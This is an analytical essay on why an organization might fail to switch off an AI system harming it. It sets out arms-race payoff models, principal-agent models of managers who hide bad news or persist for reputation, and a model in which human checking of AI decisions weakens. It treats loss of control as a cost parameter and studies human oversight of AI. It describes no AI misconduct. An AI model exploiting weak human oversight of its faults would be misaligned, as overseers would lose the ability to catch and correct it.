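# Why organizations may fail to switch off an AI system that is harming them: agency problems inside the operator

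## Why an operator that bears the harm is expected to switch off its AI

An organization that runs an AI system can normally also stop it. A system's operator is the firm or government body that trains, deploys or runs it and can stop it. A shutdown or halt is any such stop, whether partial or complete, temporary or permanent. For example, the operator might end a training run, withdraw a product, cut off some users, or suspend everything while engineers look for a fault.

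Debate about dangerous AI often concerns harm to outsiders, which laws and liability rules exist to prevent. But an AI system can also harm its operator. A faulty trading program loses its owner's money, and a government that loses control of a very powerful system is among the victims. In such cases, self-interest seems to give the operator the incentive that regulation would otherwise have to provide. If the system does its operator more harm than good, the operator should switch it off, even if every competitor keeps its own system running.

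This reasoning applies to what political scientists and economists call a unitary actor, an organization modelled as one person with one set of interests. In real organizations, particular people make the decision, and their pay, careers and reputations may depend only loosely on how well the organization does. An operator can therefore keep running a system that harms it even though everyone involved acts sensibly given their own situation. For the same reason, people may switch off a system that the organization would do better to keep.

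### Stopping as a dominant strategy

In game theory, a dominant strategy is a choice that serves a player at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other players do. A player who has one does not need to predict how the others will behave.

Suppose that two rival operators run similar systems. Each system brings its operator a gain worth 60 and an expected harm worth 100, and each operator loses a further 30 in business if the rival keeps its own system going. The numbers are invented. The payoffs to the first operator are then:

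| | Rival stops | Rival keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator stops** | 0 | −30 |
| **Operator keeps running** | −40 | −70 |

Stopping leaves the operator 40 better off in either column. The rival's choice can reduce the operator's payoff by 30, but the reduction is the same in both rows, so it doesn't affect the operator's decision.

This result holds because the harm comes from the operator's own system, so switching it off removes the harm. It also depends on the gain from running being the same whether or not the rival runs. Suppose instead that customers who leave during a halt never return, so that running is worth 110 against an active rival. The bottom right cell becomes −20, which is better than −30, so stopping no longer dominates. Stopping dominates only if the expected harm exceeds the gain from running whatever the rival does, including when falling behind hurts most.

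The payoffs in the table are reversed in the familiar picture of an arms race. In the version given in Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), a player loses one unit by building weapons and takes ten units from the other player if it has more weapons. If the other side doesn't build, a player gets 9 by building and 0 by not building. If the other side builds, the player gets −1 by building and −10 by not building. Each side does better by building whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had built, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

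Grace then changes the technology to one that destroys everything if either side builds it. In this "suicide race", building makes each side lose ten units, and a builder also loses the one unit it spent. Abstaining now dominates, yielding 0 instead of −11 if the other side abstains and −10 instead of −11 if it builds. She compares this to eating sand, which almost nobody does, even without a treaty against it, because almost nobody would gain from it. She argues that accurate information would be enough to restrain everyone except irrational people and those with unusual values.

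In her intermediate case, building brings destruction only half the time. Building alone then yields −1, building when the rival also builds yields −6, and abstaining when the rival builds still yields −10. The risk of destruction removes the reason to build first, but a player who expects the rival to build will build too.

### When a rival can cause the same disaster

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, works out the boundaries of these cases. It responds to arguments that a country months behind in advanced AI might never catch up, and that no agreement could survive the temptation to break it. In the essay's model, two sides each choose whether to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in almost every field. If neither builds, nothing changes. If one builds, it wins a prize W at the other's expense, unless it loses control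 of the system, in which case both suffer a loss D. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

The prospect of winning alone stops being attractive once the probability of losing control exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of victory and D is the harm from disaster, expressed as a positive number. If disaster is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50%. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. Above the threshold, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint and neither has a reason to break it while the other complies. The difficulty is then for each side to verify the other's restraint and give assurance of its own.

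But in the essay, restraint is not dominant over that whole range. If the rival builds, building is still the better reply, because it halves the chance of being on the losing side and adds nothing to the danger. Refraining is best whatever the rival does only when disaster is certain, and even then it only ties with building if the rival builds.

The author mentions a way out of this in a comment beneath the essay. In the model, only the winner's system can cause disaster. If the loser's system can cause it too, refraining can dominate over the whole upper range of risk. If each system fails independently and either failure is enough for disaster, building against a builder adds a second source of danger. Refraining then becomes the better reply once the probability of failure exceeds W/D. When disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is about 11%, whereas the original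 model required certainty. Dominance therefore depends on how far the harm comes from the operator's own system. An operator with a malfunctioning product is usually close to the case in the first table, but a state that fears a rival's superintelligence may not be.

### The threshold in the model of Roussel and colleagues

The most explicit treatment of stopping while a rival continues comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review. Two states compete for superintelligence, and each either races or pauses development to maximize safety. A state that pauses against a racing rival should keep its pause if

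C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P_lose − 1

The symbols have the following meanings.

- C is the cost of losing control of the technology, measured against the value of winning safely, which equals 1. The cost falls on both states, whichever of them caused it.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that loses the race without a catastrophe receives 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
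- s is the probability that a state which races and wins avoids catastrophe. A state that pauses and still wins avoids it with certainty.
- B is the boost from racing against a paused rival. It equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ stands for technological uncertainty: the lower σ is, the more surely extra speed decides the race. The letter e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.
- P_lose is the probability that the state in question would lose if both states followed the same policy. With equal capabilities it is one half.

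Take two equal states with s = 0.85, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The 15% risk is the preprint's own central assumption, which it draws from surveys of AI researchers. B is then 1.5, e^B − 1 is about 3.48, and the right-hand side comes to about 8.9. Pausing in the face of a racing rival pays once losing control costs at least 8.9 times the value of a safe win. (An intermediate line of the derivation contains an algebraic slip, but the final inequality does follow from the preprint's utility function.)

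If both states race, each has a 42.5% chance of a safe win, and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. A state that pauses alone cuts its chance of a safe win to about 18%. The chance of catastrophe falls only to about 12.3%, because the rival probably still wins with its risky system. Pausing therefore lowers the state's chance of a safe win by roughly 24 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by less than 3, so the state should pause only if catastrophe is at least about nine times as bad as a safe win is good.

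If the rival pauses too, the corresponding threshold is about 1.6. Above 8.9, pausing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whichever policy the rival follows. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does better by matching the other, and below 1.6 both race. Moderate changes in the assumptions shift these thresholds considerably. Doubling σ to 0.2, which makes the outcome of a sprint less certain, lowers the upper threshold to about 2.2. A capability gap of 0.1 at the original σ lowers it to 4.3 for the leader and raises it to 13.4 for the state behind, so in some range the leader should pause while the state behind should not.

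The model concerns states racing to superintelligence, so applying it to a firm or ministry with one deployed system is an inference. Such an operator should, however, have more reason to stop than a state in the race. A state that pauses alone gains little because its rival can still cause the catastrophe, while an operator that withdraws a loss-making system removes the source of the loss.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop their capabilities, while a safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm is ahead of the threshold, both face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms consider only this loss of profits and give no weight to the rest of society. Even so, in the paper's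 main analysis, if the hazard is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium but "pacing" still is, meaning that firms level with each other hold their capabilities at the safety threshold. At intermediate hazards both are equilibria, and at low hazards only racing is. The two firms do better by pacing than by racing once the hazard exceeds the extra profit growth from racing.

This supports the idea that a company can restrain itself for selfish reasons, but restraint is not always a dominant strategy, since at intermediate hazards the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities until deployment. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, describes firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above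 a critical market size, these firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value for them. Competition alone can therefore lead an operator to continue doing something that harms it. An operator's failure to stop is evidence of an internal problem only if stopping would have benefited the organization, given what its rivals were doing.

### The people who decide

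If losing control would cost one of the two equal states in the earlier example 12 times the value of a safe win, well above 8.9, that state should pause whatever its rival does. But an official deciding for the state might count the whole gain and only half the cost, perhaps because much of the damage would come after the official leaves office. For this official, C is 6. The payoffs below follow from the utility function of Roussel and colleagues.

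| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause, valued by the state (C = 12)** | 0.50 | −1.29 |
| **Race, valued by the state (C = 12)** | −0.78 | −1.38 |
| **Pause, valued by the official (C = 6)** | 0.50 | −0.55 |
| **Race, valued by the official (C = 6)** | −0.04 | −0.48 |

The state does better by pausing in both columns, but the official does better by pausing only if the rival pauses too. If the rival races, the official races as well, so pausing is no longer a dominant strategy, even though the technology and the rival are the same. An official who counts half the cost makes the wrong choice when the true value of C is between about 8.9 and 17.7. Above that range, even half the cost is enough to justify a pause. The gap between official and state therefore does the most damage when the danger is serious but not overwhelming.

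Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty among the limitations of their model. They treat nations as rational actors, while in reality there are "countless nested games among the actors within the nations". Their example is the United States, where a governing party tries to keep executive power through a four-year presidential cycle and may favour short-term policies over the country's long-term interest. They say only that future work could change this assumption, but it directly affects their conclusion, because they also note that players decide based on the cost they perceive rather than the actual cost. Researchers and the public increasingly perceive a danger, as the open letters and opinion polls they cite show, but this leads to a moratorium only if the people who decide come to share that perception and give it full weight in their own decisions.

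The LessWrong essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that the arithmetic applies to the heads of most leading Western AI companies, because they have publicly acknowledged the danger. Two of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, have put the probability of disaster at 10% or more. But the arithmetic also depends on how bad disaster would be for a person relative to how good success would be, and there individuals may differ sharply from the organizations they lead. Grace mentions one such difference: a delay of some years matters little to future generations, but people alive now might die before the medical advances they hope for from AI.

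*Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), written primarily by Grace, gives a sharper example. A developer must either deploy the largest model so far or try to call off the project. The developer believes that models become a threat to human existence at some unknown scale, and that there is a 1% chance this model is the dangerous one. This person cares greatly about humanity's future, though less than ten times as much as about their own career, which would suffer badly if they halted the work.

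Even if the future were worth ten careers to this person, a 1% chance of losing it would weigh only as much as a tenth of one career. If the developer would lose more than that by halting, halting isn't worth it to them. This can be true even of a developer who understands the risk and wishes no one harm, because stopping benefits everyone alive and everyone yet to be born, while the developer alone bears the loss. Where several developers could each deploy such a model, according to the page, the belief that someone else will do it anyway makes the expected loss from deploying seem even smaller.

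Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes between what people are doing and what it is in their interests to do. Cities may compete to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether treasure or enemy soldiers are inside. Similarly, the fact that AI companies are hurrying doesn't show that hurrying benefits them. Grace treats the mismatch mainly as a mistake about incentives. The developer with the 1% model suggests a second explanation, in which hurrying benefits the people who decide but harms the organization.

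Economists call this an agency problem. The principal is the party whose interests are at stake, such as shareholders, a ministry or the public. The person who acts for the principal is usually called an "agent", but that word now also means a kind of AI system, so "manager" is clearer here for anyone who acts for the principal and can influence a shutdown, from an engineer to a chief executive or a minister. An agency problem arises when what serves the manager differs from what serves the principal, and the principal cannot fully observe the difference or correct it by contract. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) associate the problem with organizations whose decision-makers "do not bear a major share of the wealth effects of their decisions". They argue that such organizations usually guard against it by having some people propose and carry out decisions and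 others approve and monitor them. The gap mostly disappears in a small firm whose owners also manage it.

### A simple rule for the gap

A rule of thumb, offered here as an illustration and not as an established model, helps to keep the considerations apart. Let H be the expected harm to the organization from leaving the system running and G the expected gain. The organization should stop if

H > G

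The manager bears a share a of the harm and receives a share g of the gain. Stopping may also carry a private cost k: whatever the manager personally loses by calling a halt, such as a bonus, a promotion, a reputation for sound judgment or the project itself. The manager stops if

aH > gG + k

If a and g are equal and k is zero, the shares cancel and the manager decides as the organization would, even if both shares are tiny. A manager who bears 0.01% of the harm and receives 0.01% of the gain has only a weak incentive, but it still favors the choice that is best for the organization. A difference between the shares, or a private cost, can make the manager either too reluctant or too willing to switch the system off.

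| | Harm H | Gain G | Manager's share of harm (aH) | Manager's share of gain (gG) | Organization should | Manager will |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 0.5%, g = 1%, k = 0** | 100 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.6 | stop | continue |
| **a = 3%, g = 1%, k = 0** | 40 | 60 | 1.2 | 0.6 | continue | stop |

In the upper row, the manager shares in success twice as much as in failure. This might describe someone who collects an annual bonus and expects to change employer before the losses appear. In the lower row, a failure would hurt the manager far more than a success would help. This might describe an official who would be blamed for a scandal but get little credit for a service that works. An unnecessary shutdown is also an agency problem, though it attracts less attention than a disaster. Company records and surveys of managers provide evidence on how common such caution is.

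A small private cost of stopping can keep a manager from switching off the AI even when the manager's shares of the harm and the gain are equal. Suppose the harm H is 100, the gain G is 60, and the manager's share of each is 1%. The manager bears 1 of the harm and receives 0.6 of the gain, so without a private cost the manager stops. Any private cost k above 0.4 reverses the decision, and the organization loses 40, a hundred times that threshold. If the figures are in millions of dollars, the prospect of losing a half-million-dollar bonus is enough.

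The ratio of the two shares closely resembles one that Jackson and Morelli use to study war in *Political Bias and War*. They divide the share of the spoils that a country's pivotal decision-maker would receive by that person's share of what is at risk, and call the result political bias. A leader with a ratio of one has the same incentives as the country as a whole. The ratio might be higher for a ruler who keeps much of the plunder, and lower for an elected leader who would lose office after a defeat. If two countries are equally wealthy and each has an even chance of victory, an unbiased leader never wants war, because it destroys wealth and the expected gains and losses of territory or property cancel out. In the same situation, a leader with a ratio of two wants war whenever its cost, as a fraction of the country's wealth, is less than half the fraction that a victor seizes.

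When k is zero, the shutdown rule has the same form: the manager switches off the AI if H exceeds G multiplied by g/a. In the upper row of the table, g/a is two, so the manager would act only if harm exceeded 120. In the lower row, g/a is one third, so harm of just over 20 is enough. The official who counted half the harm from losing control also had a ratio of two.

Some evidence suggests that people in power respond to their own share of the harm. In *No Kin in the Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023) compared members of the US Congress who had draft-age sons with members who had daughters of the same age, during the twentieth-century wars for which the country conscripted soldiers. Members with draft-age sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription because of that exposure, and their support recovered once the son passed the age limit. The comparison is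 persuasive because of this recovery and because a child's sex is nearly random. However, a child's life was at risk in these votes, so the study provides little evidence of how strongly an executive would react to a possible financial loss.

The premise fails for a different reason when harm falls on outsiders or exceeds the assets a firm has to lose. Even a perfectly loyal manager would then be serving an operator whose own H is too small.

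Even when the harm reaches the operator, four things can make a manager's decision differ from the one the organization would make. Economists have formal models of how some of them determine a, g and k. Managers may have conflicting interests, because the project that endangers the organization is also the source of their pay and standing. They may also have short horizons and give near-term results more weight than the organization's long-run interest warrants. A manager judged on this year's results may then give little weight to a loss due in three years. Sunk costs, the money, time and effort that no present choice can recover, may lead managers to put still more into a failing system, especially one they chose themselves. And when responsibility is diffuse, each person who could raise the alarm may hold back, expecting someone else to do it and bear the personal burden.

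## Models of a manager who must decide whether to stop

The rule in the previous section took the private cost of stopping, k, as given. Economists have derived such costs from what the manager knows, what the principal and future employers can see, and how soon the manager's pay or job is at stake. Most of their models concern failing investments, bad loans and declining businesses, so applying them to an AI operator is an inference.

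### Bad news that only the manager has

Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, study a manager who learns before anyone else that a project will probably fail. The principal offers a contract, and the manager then decides how hard to work, which the principal cannot see. Afterwards, the manager privately learns x, the probability that the project will succeed. Hard work makes high values of x more likely. The manager reports a value of x, truthfully or not, and the principal either cancels the project or lets it run. A completed project earns the principal G if it succeeds and loses B if it fails, while a cancelled project earns and loses nothing. The principal pays the manager at the end.

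The principal and the manager are both risk-neutral. A project breaks even when x equals B/(B + G), and a principal who could see both x and the manager's effort would cancel every project below that point. The principal can't set the manager's pay below some minimum, and so can't simply fine the manager for failure.

In a small example with three kinds of project, success earns the principal 100 and failure loses 100, so the principal breaks even when the probability of success is 50%.

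| | Promising | Doubtful | Hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of success** | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| **Average result if it runs** | +80 | −20 | −80 |
| **How often it arises with hard work** | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| **How often it arises without** | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The manager dislikes hard work as much as losing 4.8, and the minimum wage is zero. If the principal never cancels anything, hard work raises the overall chance of success from 43% to 67%. A bonus of 20 for success is then just enough to make the effort worthwhile, because the 24-point increase raises the expected bonus by 4.8.

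Suppose the principal keeps this bonus, asks for early warnings and pays nothing for a cancelled project. A manager with a doubtful project can expect 8 by staying silent and nothing by speaking up. Even a manager with a hopeless project can expect 2 by staying silent. The manager therefore describes every project as promising.

The principal could get honest reports by paying the manager 8 for each cancelled project. But managers who don't work hard have more projects to cancel, so this payment also rewards idleness. With it in place, hard work raises the manager's expected pay by only 3, which is too little to make the effort worthwhile. To get both honesty and effort, the principal has to raise the bonus to 32 and the payment for a cancelled project to 12.8.

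| Policy | Bonus for success | Pay if cancelled | Average project result | Average pay | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never cancel** | 20 | none | 34 | 13.4 | 20.6 |
| **Cancel hopeless projects only** | 20 | 2 | 42 | 13.4 | 28.6 |
| **Cancel hopeless and doubtful projects** | 32 | 12.8 | 48 | 22.4 | 25.6 |
| **Accept low effort, cancel every losing project** | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24.0 |

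The principal does best by cancelling only the hopeless projects, because letting the doubtful ones run costs 6 in expected losses but saves 9 in pay.

Levitt and Snyder prove more generally that, in the best contract, the manager earns most when a project succeeds, least when it runs and fails, and an amount in between when the principal cancels it on the manager's warning. The principal always gains from cancelling at least the worst projects. But a principal who wants hard work should also commit in advance to let some losing projects run, because cancelling a project just below the break-even point saves almost nothing and substantially weakens the manager's incentives.

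These results depend on cancellation destroying evidence. Once the principal stops a project, nobody can learn whether it would have succeeded, so the principal can't use the outcome to judge how hard the manager worked. If the principal responds to a warning in a way that leaves the outcome visible, they don't have to pay extra for honesty. Levitt and Snyder's example is an investment that pays off only if the project fails. For an AI operator, preparing a fallback system would leave the outcome visible, but a shutdown would not. The principal can also get honest warnings for little pay from people who had no part in the project, such as independent auditors, although an auditor who later notices an error of their own has the same reason to hide it.

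The promise to let doubtful projects continue is hard to keep. Once the manager admits that a project is doubtful, the principal expects to lose 28 by continuing (20 on the project and 8 in bonus) and 2 by cancelling. A manager who expects the principal to cancel will call the project promising. If the principal cannot commit to the promise, it has to pay the higher price for every warning, and in the example it keeps 25.6 instead of 28.6. Levitt and Snyder find that the loss can be so large that the principal prefers to receive no warnings.

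One solution is to let the manager decide. With a bonus of 20 and a payment of just over 2 for cancelling, the manager chooses to stop hopeless projects and continue doubtful ones, which is the policy the principal would have wanted to promise. This works only if the principal can really give up the power to intervene.

Letting losing projects run benefits the principal only when the losses are moderate. If failure cost 200 instead of 100, a doubtful project would lose 80 on average, and the principal would lose 24 to save 9 in pay. But if a system harms its operator only slightly, failing to stop it may be the policy the owners themselves would have chosen.

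### Stopping as an admission

The manager in that model hides bad news because of the current contract. Managers also have to consider future employers, who may see a decision to stop as an admission of a mistake.

*Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, 1989) models this concern. A manager must choose between two projects, each suited to a different, equally likely state of the world. Some managers see the true state before choosing, and the rest discover it only after work has begun. Talented managers are defined as those more likely to see it beforehand, but nobody, including the managers, knows for certain who is talented. A manager who discovers that the project is the wrong one can switch at a cost that is, by assumption, lower than the expected gain. Future employers then make wage offers. They see which projects the manager chose and how much the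 final one earned, but not what the manager knew or when.

A manager who sees the state in time never needs to switch projects, so a switch proves that the manager found out late, which happens more often to untalented managers. Suppose that half of all managers are talented, and that 20% of talented managers and 60% of the others fail to see the state in time. After a switch, employers put the chance that the manager is talented at 25%. If every manager with the wrong project switches, that chance is 56% for those who stay with their first choice, so a manager's reputation is 31 percentage points lower after switching than after staying.

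If no manager ever switches, staying is less impressive, because employers know that some of those who stay are wrong. Poor results then also count against the manager. Suppose that a project succeeds 80% of the time if it is the right one and 30% of the time if it is the wrong one. A manager who persists with the wrong project then has an average reputation of about 45%, and switching would lower that by only about 20 points.

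To simplify the wage formula, let each point of reputation be worth one unit of future pay. If switching gains the manager at least 31 units now, every manager with the wrong project switches. If it gains 20 or less, none does. Between 20 and 31, the manager switches with a probability that makes the two choices equally attractive. Kanodia and colleagues prove a theorem with these three cases. The lost future wages are a private cost of stopping, k, and the model accounts for its size.

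The manager in this model owns the first business outright and bears the whole loss from persisting with the wrong project. A hired manager would bear less of it. If a hired manager received a tenth of the gain from switching, a switch would be certain only if the firm stood to gain more than 310 units from it.

Persistence disappears if employers can see the manager's information, because they then learn nothing new from the switch. It also disappears if employers are already almost certain about the manager's talent, or if talent makes little difference to what a manager is worth. A firm could prevent persistence by promising never to penalize a manager for switching, but Kanodia and colleagues doubt that firms can commit to this for a manager's whole career.

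They also sketch an extension in which persistence would look like a response to sunk costs. In a project with many stages, a mistake discovered later reflects worse on the manager, and more money has been spent by then. The manager would therefore admit a mistake found early but conceal one found late. An observer would see managers abandon projects with small sunk costs and continue those with large ones, even though the money already spent played no part in their reasoning.

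*Why Hang on to Losers?* (Boot 1992) reaches a similar result for the sale of business units. Managers receive private signals about the future of investments they started, while everyone can see whether they sell. In equilibrium, they sell too few units. This gives outsiders a reason to buy the company and sell what its managers would not. Government departments don't face this threat, and Boot finds it credible only for companies whose assets are neither very specialized nor very general.

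The wish to look competent can also make people change course too readily. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who adjusts an investment over time and wants to appear to be a fast learner. At first the manager overreacts to new information, because a fast learner would have good reason to act on it. Later the manager refuses to respond to new information. Similarly, a new head of an AI project might halt it on weak evidence, while one who has run it for years might ignore strong evidence.

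Reputation matters most when a project seems to be going well. *Experimenting with Career Concerns* (Halac and Kremer, 2018) models a manager who runs a project of unknown quality. A bad project fails from time to time and a good one never does. Only the manager sees the failures, while the market sees only whether the project is still running. The manager cares about the project's earnings and the market's opinion of it. In equilibrium, the manager abandons the project at the first failure if that failure comes before a certain date. After that date, the manager keeps the project running even when it is certain to lose money.

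Suppose that a project earns 0.2 a year, each failure costs 1, and a bad project fails once a year on average, so continuing a project known to be bad loses 0.8 a year. A perfect reputation is worth 1 a year to the manager, and a weaker one is worth proportionally less. Quitting reveals that the project is bad, which makes the manager's reputation worthless. As long as managers quit after a first failure, the market grows more confident in every project that continues. Once its confidence reaches 80%, the reputation is worth 0.8 a year, which equals the losses from continuing, and managers stop quitting. This takes about 17 months if the market's confidence starts at 50%, and about six and a half months if it starts at 70%. Managers of an AI system with a good public record could be in this position if no one else sees its failures.

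In Halac and Kremer's full model, there is an intermediate range of cases in which managers hide their failures after a certain date. Within that range, the distortion is worse when the project's expected quality is higher, even though fewer projects are then bad. Perfect public information about quality removes the distortion, but a sufficiently imprecise signal makes it worse on average, because a favourable result brings that date forward. By the same reasoning, if an AI system passes a weak safety test, its managers might be less willing to withdraw it later. Managers also persist too long with projects that reveal their quality through success, such as a search for a breakthrough, but for those projects public information always helps.

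### Persistence that serves the organization

Some delays do not come from an agency problem. In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argue that it is often rational to consider past spending. Heavy past spending can be a sign that a project is nearly finished. A reputation for finishing projects can be valuable in dealings with partners and rivals. Someone who has spent most of a limited budget may also be unable to afford an alternative. The information about progress and the reputation can benefit the organization as well as the manager.

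Waiting can also be valuable because it lets the organization decide with better information. Suppose that a faulty AI system costs its operator 10 a month. After one more month, engineers will know whether they can repair it. There is a 30% chance that they can, and the repaired system would be worth 60. If the only alternative is to scrap the system now, the operator should wait, because the expected gain of 18 exceeds the 10 that waiting costs.

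But a shutdown can be temporary. If the operator can pause the system while the engineers work and restart it later at a cost of 5, pausing yields 30% of 55, or 16.5, compared with 8 from running it in the meantime. The value of waiting is a reason to keep a system running only if stopping is harder to reverse than continuing. When continuing might cause irreversible harm, the value of waiting is a reason to stop.

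*A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment* (Lambrecht and Myers, 2007) models a firm in a declining industry and calculates the level of demand at which closing it and returning its capital to investors would maximize total value, taking into account the value of waiting. In the model, managers of firms with too little debt always close too late by this standard unless a takeover intervenes, although generous severance terms ("golden parachutes") may speed them up. The model can distinguish sensible patience from an agency problem because it specifies the best closing point, but an outsider looking at a real AI system usually has no comparable figure.

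Persistence can also be a mistake. Psychologists have proposed that people need to justify their past choices to themselves, or that they keep mental accounts which they don't like to close at a loss. A manager who persists for these reasons misjudges the harm H or the gain G in the rule from the previous section, and may sincerely believe that continuing is best for the organization. A manager who persists to protect a reputation has a large k in that rule. This manager can estimate H and G correctly and know that the organization would be better off stopping.

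An observer will find it hard to tell whether a manager persists to protect a reputation or to justify the original decision privately. Prendergast and Stole relate their results to psychological research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, because behaviour that looks like self-deception can come from a calculated wish to seem competent. Replacing the manager does not distinguish the two explanations, since it removes both motives: a newcomer has no launch decision to justify and no reputation that depends on it. A better test is to make the manager's information public. In the model of Kanodia and colleagues, every manager with the wrong project then switches, whereas someone who needs to justify the choice privately might still persist. *The role of information asymmetry in escalation phenomena* (Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, 2009) reports an experiment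 in which private information played a key role in when people escalated. This supports the reputational explanation but does not exclude the psychological one.

### Short horizons

Managers fear a halt because of their reputations, but the timing of their rewards matters too. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, a 1989 paper by the economist Jeremy Stein, shows why managers can still have reason to inflate current results when investors expect this and discount them. In the model, managers care partly about today's share price and can raise current earnings at the expense of larger future earnings. Investors see the earnings but not how managers produced them.

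A shutdown that investors cannot see fits this pattern. Suppose that switching off an AI system would lower this year's earnings by 10 and prevent a loss of 15 next year. Investors treat unexpected changes in earnings as news about the whole business, so each unit of unexpected change moves the share price by 3.

If investors expect managers to switch off such systems, a manager who leaves one running reports earnings 10 higher than expected, and the share price rises by 30. Investors will come to expect this and discount earnings accordingly. A manager who then switches the system off reports earnings 10 lower than expected. Investors conclude that the business is weaker, and the price falls by 30 even though the firm's true value rises by 5. A manager who puts more than one seventh of the total weight on today's price and the rest on true value therefore keeps the system running. Investors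 correctly expect this and price the shares on that basis, but the firm still loses 5 because no single manager can gain by behaving better than investors expect.

This result holds only if investors can't see the halt. If the operator announces the shutdown and its cost, investors have no reason to mistake the lost earnings for a weak business. But they may wonder why management launched the system, the problem that Kanodia and colleagues describe.

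A manager's concern for their own career can produce the same preference for quick results. M. P. Narayanan's *Managerial Incentives for Short-Term Results* (1985) describes managers who have private information about the firm's decisions and choose projects that pay off early, in order to establish a reputation and raise their wages sooner. The incentive is weaker for managers with more experience, because employers already know more about them, and for those with longer contracts, because they have more time to prove themselves.

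*Hedge funds signaling and optimal lockup* models both investors and managers as rational and estimates that the average manager who opens a new fund gives up 1.46 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation. Among funds that survive their first year, the figure falls to 0.8 points. Lockups, which prevent investors from withdrawing money for a fixed period, reduce the distortion but do not remove it. These figures come from a model fitted to one industry, so they are of little use for estimating how much an AI operator would lose.

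van Binsbergen, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Career Concerns, Short Termism, and Real Options*, add that short-term strategies reveal a fund manager's skill sooner. This suits new managers even if they are unskilled: those who do well can stay, and those who do badly can leave, which limits what they lose.

A review by David Hirshleifer identifies a related incentive for managers to bring good news forward and delay bad news. A shutdown usually does the opposite, because it makes a loss visible now and the harm it prevents never becomes visible.

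### The same incentives before an election

For an elected official, voters take the place of investors and employers. *Policy Gambles*, a 2004 paper by Sumon Majumdar and Sharun Mukand, deals with governments that want to be re-elected. Halac and Kremer list it among studies of how concern for reputation distorts decisions.

In a simple example of this incentive, a minister has launched an automated system and learns privately that it does more harm than good. A minister who leaves it running has a 55% chance of winning the election if no problem becomes visible before the vote, and a 15% chance if the harm becomes public. If the minister halts it, voters infer that launching it was a mistake, and the chance of winning is 45%.

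Halting the system improves the minister's chance of winning the election only if the harm has more than a 25% chance of emerging before the vote. At 20%, a minister who keeps the system running has a 47% chance of winning. Harm that would emerge after the election doesn't affect this choice, however large it is. The minister is therefore more likely to halt the system early in the term, when there is more time for the harm to emerge. A new government, which did not launch the system, can halt it without admitting anything.

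This case assumes that the minister cares only about winning and that voters cannot tell a sensible halt from an admission of incompetence. A minister who also cares about the public, or who expects to serve several terms, would take some of the later harm into account.

Short horizons can also favour stopping. If an AI system disrupts services this year and will save money only in three years, an official who leaves next year sees mainly the disruption and may cancel a system worth keeping. Whether impatience leads to too many shutdowns or too few depends on whether the harm or the gain comes first. Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers come late, after a period of useful operation, but a faulty product may anger customers in its first week.

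### Whether anyone finds out

In all these models, the manager learns about the problem without having to look for it. In a real organization, someone has to check, and an AI system can give them less reason to.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans model a principal who gives authority over a decision either to an AI system or to a person. The person's interests differ somewhat from the principal's, and the AI's choices follow the principal's interests more closely. But the person can find out, with effort, which option is better. A person who expects the AI to decide has less reason to make this effort, since the findings will seldom affect the outcome. A principal who values the effort may therefore leave the decision to the person, or deliberately invest less in making the AI reliable.

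Suppose settling a case correctly is worth 10 to an employee, and the effort of investigating is equivalent to a loss of 1. If the employee's findings determine half of all cases, investigating has an expected benefit of 5, so it is worthwhile. If the AI decides 95% of cases whatever the employee finds, the expected benefit is 0.5, too little to justify the effort, and the employee stops investigating. Decisions may still be better on average because the AI is good at the task, but the organization no longer has people investigating who would notice if the AI got worse.

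This makes a needed shutdown less likely even if everyone is honest. Suppose that employees have an 80% chance of discovering a serious fault if they check the system and a 20% chance if they don't, and that half of those who discover one report it. If they don't check, the chance that a report reaches the person with authority to stop the system falls from 40% to 10%. Paying for bad news, as Levitt and Snyder propose, would help only with the faults that employees have found. Even if everyone who found a fault reported it, the chance would rise only to 20%.

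The argument applies most directly to systems that make routine decisions, where employees could check individual cases. It is weaker where the operator employs people solely to look for faults, because their pay and standing need not depend on how often they overrule the AI. But they may have another reason to stay quiet if their findings threaten a project their own jobs depend on.

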